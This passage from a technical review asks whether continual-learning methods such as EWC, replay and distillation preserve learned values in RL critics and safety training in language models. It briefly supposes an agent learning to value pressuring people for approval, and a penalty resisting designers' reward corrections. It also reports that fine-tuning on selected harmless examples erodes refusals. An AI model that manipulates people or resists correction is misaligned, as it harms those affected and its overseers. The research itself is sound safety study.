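The same methods helped much less when Peire, Li and Schuller trained a network to recognise emotions from EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. *Affect and Effect* (2026) used two datasets of recordings from people watching film clips. DREAMER has 23 people and four emotion categories, and SEED has 15 people and three. Each person counted as a task, and the network learned one person after another. The table gives the final average accuracy and the average drop, in percentage points, in accuracy on each earlier person since the network learned that person's data.

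| Method | DREAMER, accuracy | DREAMER, fall | SEED, accuracy | SEED, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 29.7% | 51.9 | 52.4% | 29.9 |
| EWC | 34.9% | 24.4 | 52.2% | 14.3 |
| SI | 33.7% | 30.8 | 50.9% | 19.3 |
| MAS | 33.2% | 39.7 | 50.1% | 20.9 |

EWC halved the forgetting on both datasets but did not raise the final accuracy on SEED. The protected network learned less about each new person, so it had less to forget. A low forgetting score can therefore be misleading unless the experimenter also reports how much the network learned. None of the methods significantly improved accuracy on people the network had not yet seen.

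Peire and colleagues partly blame the importance estimates, because a noisy gradient can make a weight look important. In EEG, much of the noise comes from muscle movements and poor electrode contact. They found that SI's scores rose with the variance of the gradients, with correlations of 0.94 on DREAMER and 0.91 on SEED. But they varied the noise by changing the minibatch size, and Benzing had found that SI works because of minibatch noise. The correlations therefore show that noise inflates the scores, but they don't show that SI picks out the wrong weights.

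Their other main explanation is more convincing. The gradients for successive people often pointed in conflicting directions, so changes that improved results for one person worsened them for the next. Better importance estimates would not resolve this conflict. Peire and colleagues also conclude that the methods are very sensitive to the order in which the model trains on people. With EWC on DREAMER, the score on unseen people ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 (out of 1) across five orders. Without protection, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.30, so the penalty doesn't seem to cause the sensitivity.

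EWC can even do worse than no protection, depending on the measure. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained a model to reconstruct brain scans of healthy older people, then of people with neurodegenerative disease, then of people with developmental and psychiatric conditions, and then of people with tumours. They measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original, in decibels. Forgetting on this measure was 5.9 decibels without protection, 10.2 with EWC, and 0.03 with their own method, which freezes the modules that matter most to earlier scans. On a measure of structural similarity, however, EWC had the best average score by a small margin (0.835, against 0.829 without protection and 0.810 with freezing).

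### Rivals on language models

Recent comparisons of methods for training language models on a sequence of tasks often leave out EWC, and most of the evidence concerns other methods. According to *MSSR* (2026), replay is more practical because it is difficult to estimate importance reliably across billions of weights. In one of the few direct tests, Wiest's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, EWC did no better than no protection.

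Replay and distillation have the strongest record. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation*, trained a model with four billion weights on eight varied tasks in turn. The model's final average score was 59.7 without protection and 62.6 with replay of 50 stored examples. Their distillation method keeps only old prompts, has the previous model answer them, and trains the new model to match the previous model's probabilities. With this method the average was 64.5, but scores varied enough between runs that the lead over replay is uncertain.

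Distillation can preserve the format of a model's answers without preserving their accuracy, so checking only the format can make it look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues taught a model with 1.7 billion weights to solve mathematics problems and mark its final answer in a set way, and then trained it on summarisation and creative writing. With distillation, the model still used the marker 89% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it. But it got only 24% of the answers right, compared with 30% without distillation and 46% before the later training.

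In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) trained a smaller model on logic, mathematics, coding, safety and instruction-following in turn, using a specialist model as the teacher for each. Without replay, the model finished 6.2 points below one that learned from all five specialists together. Replaying old prompts, with the model's previous version as the teacher, recovered 5.8 of those points.

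Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which LoRA reduced forgetting but also reduced learning. This is the usual trade-off between stability and plasticity, though LoRA doesn't involve estimating which weights matter.

Another approach is to change what the model learns from. In on-policy training, a model learns from its own responses, so its behaviour may need to change less. Several studies found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example answers. Self-distillation aims for the same benefit when no reward is available. The model writes its own answer to a question, and a copy of the model that can also see a worked example supplies the target probabilities for each token of that answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani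 and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method causes much less forgetting than ordinary training on examples.

It is unclear whether self-distillation is better than reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that the same kind of self-distillation forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. They think self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable, but a model that is its own teacher can amplify its own errors.

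Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting either. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on five recent tasks that combine images and text. With the best of the standard reinforcement-learning methods they tried, the model's accuracy averaged 70.1% immediately after it learned each task, but 55.9% after all five. Some of these methods can penalise the model for departing from its old behaviour, but they measure the departure on the new task's inputs. They found that this penalty slowed new learning without reliably reducing forgetting. To protect old behaviour, a penalty has to reflect the situations in which that behaviour occurs.

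Their method is closely related to EWC and provides the best recent evidence that protecting selected weights reduces forgetting in a large model. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them. Final accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.3%, and the model learned new tasks almost as well as before. Marking the same number of weights at random gave only 56.2%, so the improvement depended on which weights were protected.

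The distance a weight moves is a surprising measure of its importance, since SI deliberately corrects for that distance. Luo and colleagues argue that weights with high Fisher information tend to receive larger updates, so distance ranks weights roughly by importance. This would not hold for every network, but the comparison with random weights suggests it held well enough in theirs.

The shape of the penalty mattered almost as much. Under a squared penalty like EWC's, even a weak push moves a weight slightly. Luo and colleagues instead penalised the absolute size of the movement. Their penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, so a weight stays where it is unless the new task pushes harder than the penalty pulls. When they used a squared penalty on the same weights, final accuracy was only 57.4%. They think many small movements added up to a large loss of accuracy. Every protected weight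 had the same stiffness, so this wasn't a test of EWC itself. Still, it suggests that an engineer who wants to protect values should try a penalty that holds important weights still against weak pushes.

Wu and colleagues also found evidence that choosing weights by importance helps. In one experiment, they taught a model 1,125 invented facts. Blocking the changes with the highest Fisher-based scores gave a better balance of old and new performance than shrinking all the changes equally. About 1% of the weights accounted for nearly three quarters of the estimated damage.

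### What protection costs

For a model with four billion weights, EWC's anchors and importances add eight billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Distillation needs one extra copy of the model during training, which takes half as much memory, and Li and colleagues' replay needed only 50 stored examples. The advantage of a weight penalty is therefore that it needs no old data during later training, not that it saves memory. This matters when the data are private, as with brain recordings, or when nobody has them, as with Gemma2. Luo and colleagues add that computing and storing importances is especially awkward when training is spread over many machines.

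Finding a good λ also takes a lot of computation. The best values that van de Ven and Tolias found for Split MNIST were several orders of magnitude larger than those researchers usually try. They think this explains why EWC did badly on that test in some earlier studies, even when the network was given the task's identity. Šliogeris and colleagues needed about four hours on eight high-end chips for each of the six values of λ they tried. At the highest value, a trillion, the model hardly changed. An engineer can repeat an experiment with a different λ, but a system that learns throughout its working life can't start over to find out which λ would have been best.

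The weights also become harder to change as importances accumulate. As Peire and colleagues' networks went through the series of people, the weights moved less and less, until the networks could hardly adapt to anyone new. They used online EWC with γ = 0.9. If every person added the same amount of importance, the total would level off at ten times that amount, which could still make the weights too hard to change for useful learning.

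This stiffness differs from loss of plasticity, which also affects networks with no penalty holding their weights in place. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in *Nature* that standard networks gradually lose their ability to learn over a long series of tasks. Wu and colleagues saw a related effect in the language model OLMo-3, which became harder to teach after each stage of its later training.

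The two problems need different solutions. Lowering λ or discarding old importances fixes stiffness immediately, but it can't restore plasticity that the network has lost. Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity by continually resetting a few little-used neurons. An engineer can find out which problem a network has by copying it, removing the penalty from the copy and checking whether the copy learns normally.

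### Conditions that favour weight penalties

Weight penalties work best when old and new tasks are related enough for one solution to serve both. Zenke and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of photographs and then on five more groups of ten classes. With SI, it did at least as well on each later group as a network trained on that group alone, which suggests that the earlier learning helped. The tasks in the EEG data had much less in common, because one person's brain activity was a poor guide to another's.

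The network also needs spare capacity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared which weights mattered to each of two shuffled-digit tasks. When only a small square of pixels was shuffled, the two tasks relied on much the same weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. Tasks can use separate weights only while the network has some that no earlier task needs. This is one reason to keep the sequence of tasks short, and the successes on MNIST involved only five or ten tasks.

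An engineer protecting values could meet some of these conditions. Keeping the penalty for value training but dropping those for ordinary skills would stop the stiffness from building up as the agent learned more skills. Ensuring that the agent knows which task it faces is harder. Accuracy on Split MNIST was 99% with a label identifying the pair of digits and 20% without one. An agent at work gets no such label, so it has to recognise when a situation calls for one of its values.

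## What happens when the protected weights encode a value function?

In the tests on digits and photographs, the right answers never changed, since a picture of a 7 remains a 7 however many other pictures the network trains on. The correct output of a value function, or critic, can change, because the reward it should predict depends on how the world works and on what the agent will do next. Protecting a critic's weights can therefore preserve either accurate predictions or mistaken ones.

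### A moving target

Many agents learn a value for each action in each situation, Q(s, a), instead of a single value for the situation. Temporal-difference learning then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is again the reward just received and the maximum runs over the actions available in the new situation, s′. If the world changes, r and s′ may change too. In agents with a separate network for choosing actions, the target also shifts when that network's choices shift. And because the critic itself supplies Q(s′, a′), every change to one prediction alters the targets for others.

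This last dependence makes a critic unusually sensitive to a penalty. Suppose situation A always leads to situation B, B gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. A well-trained critic assigns B a value of 10 and A a value of 9. If B's reward falls to 2, the correct values become 2 and 1.8. Now add a penalty that pulls each value towards its old value as strongly as learning pulls it towards its target. B settles halfway between 2 and 10, at 6. A's target is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of 1.8, so A settles halfway between 5.4 and 9, at 7.2. If A's target had been the correct 1.8, the same penalty would have left A at 5.4. Temporal-difference learning passes B's error back to A, where it adds to the penalty's direct effect.

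If B still gave a reward of 10, and its value had slipped only because the agent was learning something unrelated, the same penalty would be pulling the critic back towards the truth. The importance scores can't be used to tell these two cases apart. EWC needs a probability for each output, but a critic produces a single number, so *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) treats that number as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1. The Fisher information of weight i is then the average of (∂Q/∂θ_i)², which measures how strongly the predicted value responds to the weight. One advantage over the classifier version is that importance doesn't fade as the predictions improve. But the formula contains neither the reward nor the prediction error, so a weight that contributes to a badly wrong value can get as much protection as one that contributes to an accurate value.

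### Ten Atari games in one network

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a value function in the paper that introduced the method. Their network predicted the value of each of 18 joystick actions in Atari games, and the trained agent almost always took the action with the highest predicted value. The same weights therefore encoded the agent's value estimates and controlled its behaviour.

Each experiment used ten games drawn at random from a pool of 19, in each of which an agent trained on that game alone could reach human level within 50 million frames. The agent played the ten games in long stretches and in random order, returning to each several times. EWC began to protect a game only after the agent had played it for 20 million frames. Starting earlier would probably have anchored the network to a beginner's estimates. Each game was scored from 0, for random play, to 1, for human-level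 play or better, so the highest possible total was 10.

With plain training, the agent's total score stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several games and outscored the unprotected agent once it began returning to protected games. It still scored lower than ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

The agent had several aids besides the penalty. A separate module identified the game from the pixels and created a new category when no known game fitted. Every layer of the network had separate offsets and scaling factors for each game. The agent also stored recent experience from each game separately and replayed it during training, and its network had about four times as many weights as the standard one. Replacing the module's prediction with the game's true name improved the total score only modestly, so the recognition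 worked well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not remove the other aids one by one, so their experiment doesn't show how well the penalty would work without them.

The scores also measure only how well the agent plays, so they can miss changes in the values it assigns to actions. If later training added 5 to the value of every action in a situation, the agent would still choose the same action there and get the same score. But the shift would matter to an agent that used its critic to compare future situations.

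### Penalising the critic of a robot arm

Many later agents use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward they will bring. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high predicted values. Once training ends, the agent needs only the actor.

Continual World is a test for agents of this kind. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks in sequence, such as using a hammer, closing a tap and pulling a stick, and then repeats the sequence, training for a million steps on each task each time. In the table, success is the average across all tasks at the end of training, and forgetting is the average fall in success on each task after the agent finished learning it. Forward transfer compares the agent's speed of learning with that of a new agent. It is 0 if they learn equally fast and negative if earlier training slows the agent down.

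| Method | Success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Uniform penalty | 43% | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| MAS | 51% | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 60% | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 80% | 0.00 | 0.19 |

EWC nearly eliminated forgetting and slowed new learning less than the uniform penalty or MAS did. PackNet, which reserves some weights for each task and then freezes them, did better. But none of these results is evidence that a penalty can protect a value function, because Wołczyk and colleagues applied the methods only to the actor and let the critic change freely.

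When Wołczyk and colleagues applied EWC to the critic as well, the agent did far worse. Replay also failed, with a success rate of only 12%, even though the agent had kept all its past experience. Replay unavoidably constrains the critic too, which they suspect caused the failure.

A year later, the same group examined the critic more closely in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022). They first tuned the protection of the actor, then added a penalty on the critic using EWC, a uniform penalty, or cloning (a form of distillation), with strengths from 10⁻¹⁰ to 100. With all three methods, the weakest penalties made no difference, and performance fell once the strength passed some threshold. With cloning, for example, the success rate was 82% without a critic penalty and 77% with a penalty of 0.001, and it fell further as the penalty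 grew.

An old critic still helped as a starting point, but only if it could change. In tests on pairs of tasks, carrying over the critic from the first task gave a forward transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for carrying over the actor. When the researchers froze everything in the critic except its final layer, forward transfer fell to −1.29. It was negative for all 100 pairs, including the ten in which the second task was the same as the first.

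Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that temporal-difference learning is highly sensitive to the bias that a penalty introduces, as in the example with A and B. The errors can then spread, because the actor learns from the critic's mistaken value estimates, and the actor's choices determine what experience the critic learns from next.

Their experiments also measured very little of the benefit of protecting a critic, though they measured most of the harm. The trained robot acts without using its critic, so a critic that has forgotten the hammer does no harm unless the robot has to train on the hammer again. Wołczyk and colleagues call a forgetful critic controversial for this reason, because it has to learn from scratch when a task returns. An agent that keeps using its learned value function to choose between plans, as Byrnes's brain-like agent does, would act differently if it lost a valuation.

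Protecting only the actor remains a reasonable choice for robots. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) applies online EWC to the actor and refreshes the critic for each task, so that the controller can adapt to new conditions. But in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), EWC reduced but did not eliminate forgetting in an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and changing the penalty strength made little difference.

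However, an actor-only penalty protects the agent's habits rather than its values. The agent keeps its old behaviour in the old situations, but its estimates of what is worth doing may change completely. If training resumes in those situations, the new estimates will push the actor away from that behaviour.

### Keeping old valuations up to date

In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) studied agents like the Atari player, which have a single network that estimates action values. The agents learned five versions of a game in turn and went through the sequence four times. In the hardest game, the agent had to reach a staircase in a series of rooms, some of which had darkness, monsters or traps. The table gives the return averaged over the five versions and all of training.

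| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.60 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.55 |
| EWC | 0.72 |
| Double Q-learning, no protection | 0.77 |
| Stored values | 0.64 |
| Stored values, with refreshing and an early start | 0.91 |

EWC helped in this game, although its penalty applied directly to the value function. Double Q-learning helped slightly more without protecting any weights. It improves how the values are learned by correcting a known error in the target, which is usually too high because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates. In two simpler games, EWC reduced forgetting but left the agent with lower scores.

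The stored-values method keeps a sample of old situations and actions with the values the network gave them, and penalises the network for departing from those values. In the room game, runs split sharply between doing well and failing entirely. The failures began with agents that had not properly learned the first room when the method recorded the network's values. The penalty then seems to have held those agents to their bad estimates, and they did badly in similar rooms later.

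Poole and colleagues made three changes: their agent collected examples throughout training, applied the penalty from the start, and regularly replaced the stored values for whichever task it was practising. In this game, collecting examples throughout without the other two changes did very badly, with an average return of 0.24. Also replacing the stored values raised the return to 0.79, and applying the penalty from the start instead raised it to 0.86. In the other two games, however, the versions that collected examples throughout and never replaced the stored values did worst.

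An EWC user could copy this approach by moving the anchor and remeasuring importance each time the agent had practised a task. This would protect a valuation from interference while the agent worked on other tasks, but not from revision, because each refresh would anchor the weights to whatever the current rewards had taught.

### Valuations that change at several speeds

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018) avoids fixed anchors by using the Benna–Fusi model, which links each synapse to a chain of variables, each slower to change than the last. The paper's simplest agent kept a table of action values for a 10 × 10 grid, with a chain of three variables for each value. Every 10,000 episodes, the reward moved to the opposite corner. An ordinary agent adapted slowly each time, while the agent with chains adapted much faster from the second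 move on.

In a snapshot from the training, the first variables in the chains, which guide behaviour, held only the value of the current corner. The slower variables still gave some value to the previous corner, and they helped to restore that value when the reward moved back. The old valuation was therefore recoverable even after it stopped influencing the agent's choices. For a moral value this would be weak protection, because the agent could do harm before the value returned.

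In a second version, mainly the values of actions the agent had taken recently passed into the slower variables. Kaplanis and colleagues reasoned that an agent should not grow more certain of a value it has had no chance to test. This version was the quickest to find the reward again after it moved.

They then gave every weight in an agent's neural network a chain of 30 variables and had the agent alternate between balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit. Agents without chains, tested at several learning rates, learned to balance the pole at first but often could not relearn it after a period of catching fruit. The agent with chains relearned it quickly every time. The method needed no signal that the task had changed, but training took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

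Forgetting occurred even when balancing the pole was the only task. Without a store of past experience to replay, no ordinary agent performed consistently well, while the agent with chains usually performed perfectly. Kaplanis and colleagues think that an agent that balances well sees only upright poles, so new learning overwrites its values for tilted ones and it can no longer respond well when the pole eventually tilts. An agent's valuation of dangerous situations could erode in the same way, because an agent that avoids them gets no practice at judging them.

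These results come from small problems, with three runs per agent. In early trials with larger networks on Atari games, agents with chains struggled to perform as well as ordinary agents.

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* compares such chains with online EWC in worlds that change gradually. In one set of tests, a simulated body such as a humanoid or a four-legged walker had to keep moving while its mass drifted. In another, the agent moved through slippery rooms where a green box gave a reward of +1 and a yellow box gave −1, until the two rewards swapped. When applied to networks that estimate action values, the chains beat EWC, and both beat methods that restore plasticity by resetting some of the weights.

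This result is more favourable to protecting a critic than Continual World's, but the comparison was with resetting weights, which is itself destructive. Protection is also better suited to gradual change. If a body is slightly heavier than it was an hour ago, most of the critic's old value estimates are still nearly right, whereas a critic trained on hammering is of little use for closing a tap.

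### Predictions and rewards

The same work offers a way to separate what an agent expects from what it wants. It writes each action value as

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

The list ψ, known as the successor features, predicts how much of each feature the agent will encounter after the action, with later encounters discounted. The list w gives the reward for each feature. Suppose ψ is 0.8 for the green box and 0.1 for the yellow one. With rewards of 1 and −1, the action's value is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the rewards swap, the value immediately becomes −0.7, and the agent doesn't have to relearn where the boxes are. The agent will then behave differently, so ψ will eventually need to change too.

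The chains worked best when applied to ψ, especially when the changes in mass were large, with w left free to change with the rewards. An engineer who wanted to preserve values while knowledge grew would do the reverse, holding w fixed and letting ψ learn. An ordinary critic stores knowledge and values in the same weights, and an importance score can't separate them. Even dividing them between ψ and w doesn't separate them completely, because the network learns its own features. If the feature for the green box came to represent something else, a fixed w would assign reward to the wrong thing.

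The list w is a very simple reward model, meaning a learned prediction of reward. Developers of language models often train much larger ones on pairs of answers, using people's judgements of which is better. In one respect such a model should be easier to protect than a critic. Its targets come from recorded human judgements and not from its own predictions, so an error in one place doesn't corrupt the targets elsewhere. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

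p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the model gives to the two answers. The Fisher information of weight i is then the average of

p(1 − p) · (∂(r₁ − r₂)/∂θ_i)².

EWC therefore applies directly, but with the same weakness as in a classifier. Other things being equal, a pair in which the model gives one option a 99% probability adds about a twenty-fifth as much to the estimated importance of the weights as a pair in which it gives each option 50%.

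Protecting a critic can't repair a faulty reward. In Byrnes's example, an agent can earn reward by pressuring people to approve. If the critic has already learned to value pressure, protection preserves that value, but if it hasn't, protection can limit how much it learns to. Suppose the critic values pressure at 0 and training on the faulty reward would eventually raise that value to 10. A penalty that pulls as strongly as the learning does lets the value rise to 5, and one nine times as strong lets it rise to 1. But if the designers later correct the reward, the same penalty will resist the correction.

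When the reward is wrong, protection helps by making the critic a worse predictor of that reward. If the agent is scored by the same reward, this benefit will look like a failure. A penalty on the critic could therefore still be useful despite the poor results from Continual World, though those results do show that a broad penalty can greatly reduce performance. To test whether a penalty protects values, an experimenter would need to train the agent on a flawed reward and score it on what the designers wanted.

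## Do they preserve safety training in language models?

A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many models go through further training, called fine-tuning, for customers who want better mathematics or knowledge of a particular business. Fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when all the new examples are harmless.

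How much further training weakens a model's safety training depends on the new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, taught the model LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then trained it on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Afterwards it complied with 66% of harmful requests, compared with 6% when the new task was labelling 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found weakened safety in models specialised for mathematics and code, but not in a medical model.

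Ordinary interference is part of the explanation. A set of mathematics problems contains no refusals, so nothing in the loss preserves them, and every example rewards the model for answering. Refusals may also be unusually easy to lose. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, teaching the model to open with a refusal. If so, a small change in how responses begin could undo that training.

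### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model predicts with probability p, so better prediction means smaller files. They consider a model trained on a very large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and a still smaller one (fine-tuning). Under certain assumptions about the data, they prove that as the fine-tuning dataset grows, compression worsens faster for the alignment data than for the pretraining data, by a factor of about the ratio of their sizes. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data, compression of the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to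 two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem doesn't quite describe fine-tuning, because it assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. Fine-tuning uses only the new examples, and nothing in its loss pulls the model towards the pretraining text. Elasticity is therefore a claim about where models tend to end up, whereas EWC adds terms to the loss that pull the weights towards their earlier values.

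Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three versions of a model at successive points in its training and trained each to imitate the others. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. However, some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example), and the models imitating an earlier version had already had more training, which may have made the task easier.

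Second, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. This rebound was stronger in larger models (up to seven billion weights) and in models with more pretraining. If the pattern continues in today's much larger models, extra safety training alone won't make their values durable. But the rebound tests used unsafe examples, so they don't directly explain why harmless ones weaken refusals.

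Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, investigated which harmless examples most weaken a model's safety training. For each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 general instructions with answers, they measured the size of the gradient it produced in an aligned model. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 of the examples, selected in one of three ways. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% when they selected the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% when they selected at random, and to 5.8% when they selected examples with gradients close to the median size. LLaMA-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

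The examples with large gradients mostly had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 55 for the middle group. Aligned models tend to give long answers, so training on short ones works against this tendency. As the elasticity account predicts, the models trained on these examples ended up with output probabilities closer to those of their pretrained versions. There was also weak evidence that the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients pointed that way slightly more (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41), but there was no such relationship in the middle layers.

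A simpler explanation is that large gradients move the model further in whatever direction they point. Bach and colleagues argue against this because clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, reduced the attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting examples reduced it to 10.2%. But clipping is a weak test because it shrinks a batch's combined gradient without reducing the share that comes from the examples with the largest gradients, and AdamW, the optimiser Bach and colleagues used, largely cancels out changes in overall gradient size. Short answers can't be the whole explanation, since Alssum and colleagues' film-review task required very short answers and did the least damage.

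Selecting examples could complement a weight penalty. EWC stiffens the springs that hold the weights, while selecting gentler examples weakens the push against them.

### EWC against replay and distillation

*Unforgotten Safety* tests EWC on refusals most directly. Alssum and colleagues treated safety training as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning as the second. The safety data had 10,000 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The customer's task was mathematics, film reviews or writing Python code. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Another language model judged the responses. The attack success rates below are averages over three collections of harmful requests.

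| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: solved | Reviews: attack success | Reviews: correct | Code: attack success | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Distillation (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
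| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay of stored outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

MagMax merges the weight changes from the two tasks after training. LwF penalises changes in the model's internal representation of the customer's examples and needs no safety examples. A-GEM, DER and refresh learning all keep some safety examples. A-GEM checks each update against them and removes the part that would raise the loss on them. DER also stores the safe model's scores for each possible token and penalises the new model for departing from them. Refresh learning replays the examples and adds a brief unlearning step, which uses the Fisher information to move unimportant weights the most.

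EWC reduced the attack success rate on every task, but on mathematics the model still complied with nearly half of harmful requests. On code, EWC preserved refusals much better, but the model solved less than half as many problems as the unprotected one. DER preserved refusals far better on both tasks and reduced performance only slightly.

The comparison may be unfair to EWC, because Alssum and colleagues give no value for λ and don't report tuning it. If they used the same λ throughout, it was probably too low for mathematics, where the model learned almost as well as without protection, and too high for code. A higher λ might have preserved more refusals after training on mathematics. But tuning probably wouldn't have made EWC match DER on code. With a lower λ, the model would probably have written better code but complied with more harmful requests, unless the original λ was so high that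 it made training unstable.

Alssum and colleagues then tested what happens when 10% of a customer's examples are harmful. They left out EWC because they kept only the methods that had best balanced safety and performance. Attack success rates were 77% to 87% without protection, 2% to 6% with DER, and 7% to 17% with A-GEM. The distillation figures are identical to the results with harmless data on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. When 20% of the mathematics examples were harmful, the attack success rate was 55.6% with distillation and 3.5% with DER. EWC would probably work poorly on such data too, because harmful examples push directly and persistently on the weights that refusals depend on.

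After mathematics training with some harmful examples, the model protected with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% with distillation and 1.3% without protection. The first table doesn't show this drawback. But DER needed very little old data. With 50 stored safety examples, the attack success rate was still only 3.5%. This makes EWC's advantage of needing no old data less important, because a developer who has just done safety training can usually keep 50 examples.

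### Newer models and longer sequences

Bach and colleagues tested EWC on three models newer than LLaMA2-7B, which dates from 2023. They trained each model on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical exam questions, then reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests, averaged over the four stages and three runs. The "random fifth" column is for ordinary training on a random 20% of the examples, and the "output penalty" column is for training with a penalty on departing from the aligned model's output probabilities.

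| Model | No protection | Random fifth | Output penalty | EWC | Selected by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

EWC halved the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 but made little difference on the other two models, where training on fewer examples worked better. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made LLaMA-3.1 less safe, but the figures they cite show a slight improvement. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for LLaMA-3.1 was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% without protection, but this difference is smaller than the variation in the results.

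With EWC, all three models' average task scores were within a point of their scores without protection. A penalty that barely affects new learning may be too weak, and Bach and colleagues don't state their λ. Their results therefore don't rule out that a stronger penalty would have preserved more refusals, especially on the two models where EWC made little difference.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. They combined refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias into a single safety score, which fell from 91.4 to 43.6 without protection and to 52.1 with EWC. The penalty thus prevented about 18% of the loss (about 19% on another model, Mistral-7B), but it reduced Llama's average performance on the new subjects from 62.7 to 59.4. Mixing safety examples into 10% of the training data gave Llama a safety score of 64.8, and their own method, SafeAnchor, gave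 85.2. SafeAnchor also uses the Fisher information, but it keeps the interactions between weights, and it prevents training from moving the weights in the directions that matter most to safety.

The absolute scores need some caution because even a model with perfect refusals and no bias would need a truthfulness score of at least 74% to reach 91.4, while the newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored around 40% on the same benchmark. The two groups may have scored it differently. When Guo and colleagues extended the sequence to five subjects, the unprotected model scored 24.9 and SafeAnchor scored 81.6, but they did not include EWC in that test. None of these studies tested EWC's effect on refusals in a model with more than eight billion weights or over more than four tasks.

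The examples used to measure importance also matter. Alssum and colleagues define importance by the safety training, as a test of protecting values should. Bach and colleagues describe EWC as designed to protect weights that are critical to tasks. Guo and colleagues, who recalculate EWC's importances for each subject, similarly say that it protects earlier tasks, whereas SafeAnchor protects safety. If these two groups measured importance mainly on the medical or mathematical examples, the penalty would have protected those skills, and would have protected refusals only to the extent that they used the same weights.

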